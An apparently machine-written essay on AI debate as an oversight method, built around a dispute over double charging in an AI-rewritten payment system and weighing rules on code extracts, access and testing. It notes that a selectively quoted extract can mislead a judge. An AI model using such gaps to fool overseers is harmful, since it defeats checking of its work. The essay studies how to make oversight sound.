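A restriction that leaves the honest side unable to prove its point is unjustified, whatever its other merits, because better debaters can't make up for evidence that the rules exclude. The other tests allow for trade-offs. A hospital may reasonably accept slightly less accurate verdicts to keep patients' records private, but it should find out how much accuracy it is giving up.

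### A disputed claim about code

Suppose an AI has rewritten an online shop's payment system, which has 40,000 lines of code. Alice claims that the system can never charge a customer twice for one order, and Bob disputes this. The judge is a programmer who has never seen the system. Each debater has three turns of up to 150 words and can quote 30 lines of code per turn, which software checks against the original. The judge can't open the rest of the code, run it or ask questions.

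Bob quotes the lines where the system charges the card and then records the order as paid. He says that if the system crashes between these two steps, it will restart and charge the card again. Alice quotes a line that sends a reference number with each charge, and explains that the bank ignores a repeated charge with the same number. Bob then quotes the function that creates the number. The number includes the current time, so the second attempt gets a different one. The judge can see this in a single line and sides with Bob.

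The extracts worked well here, but their success doesn't justify all the rules. Using text is easy to defend, because a voice or face would add influence without adding evidence about the code. The word limit is also reasonable, as long as a debater can ask for more space to explain a complicated fault.

The ban on opening the code is much harder to justify. If its purpose is to save time, the judge can choose not to open the code. If some files contain passwords or trade secrets, that justifies closing those files, but not all 40,000 lines. The ban also removes evidence the judge may need, because a genuine extract can mislead. The function that Bob quoted might run only during testing, and the line that shows this might be just above his extract. Alice would probably point this out, but a judge who could ask for the surrounding lines wouldn't have to depend on her. A colleague with permission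 to read the secret files could answer the judge's questions about them.

The ban on running the code is the hardest to defend. Bob could write a test that crashes the system just after a charge and then restarts it. Trusted software could run the test on a copy of the system, with imaginary cards and a simulated bank, and count the charges. If the simulated bank treats reference numbers as the real one does, a count of two would settle the dispute, while a count of one would show only that this test had found no fault.

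Both debaters have the same limits, but Alice's claim covers every possible order, while Bob needs only one order that goes wrong to refute it. Alice could never prove her claim in 90 lines, even if it were true. The rules should therefore require Bob to name a specific failure and Alice to answer only that. This unequal treatment is justified because it gives each debater something they can show. Both should have the same access to the code and the testing tools.

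The overseer can test whether the honest side can prove its point by running the debate on both the faulty system and a corrected one. In the corrected system, the reference number stays the same when the system retries, and Alice can win by quoting the function that creates it. A fault that depends on a dozen files might need more than Bob's 90 lines, which is another reason to let debaters ask for more. If neither debater can find the fault, Alice will win even though she is wrong. The verdict should therefore be "Bob has shown no fault", which is a weaker claim than "the system is safe".

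Extracts can also reveal information unrelated to double charging. If Bob could prove his case from any of five functions, he might pick one with a comment naming the colleague who wrote it. Software could remove names from the extracts without weakening the proof.

The overseer still needs to compare this channel with an open one. They could randomly assign programmers to two groups and have them judge systems already known to be faulty or sound. One group would read debates with extracts. The other would read the same debates in the same amount of time, but could also open and run the code. Each group would need to make about 200 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy. The overseer should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, since approving a faulty payment system usually costs more than rechecking a sound one. If the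 groups are about equally accurate, judges can work from extracts. If the group with extracts makes more mistakes, the overseer should open everything except the files that contain secrets.
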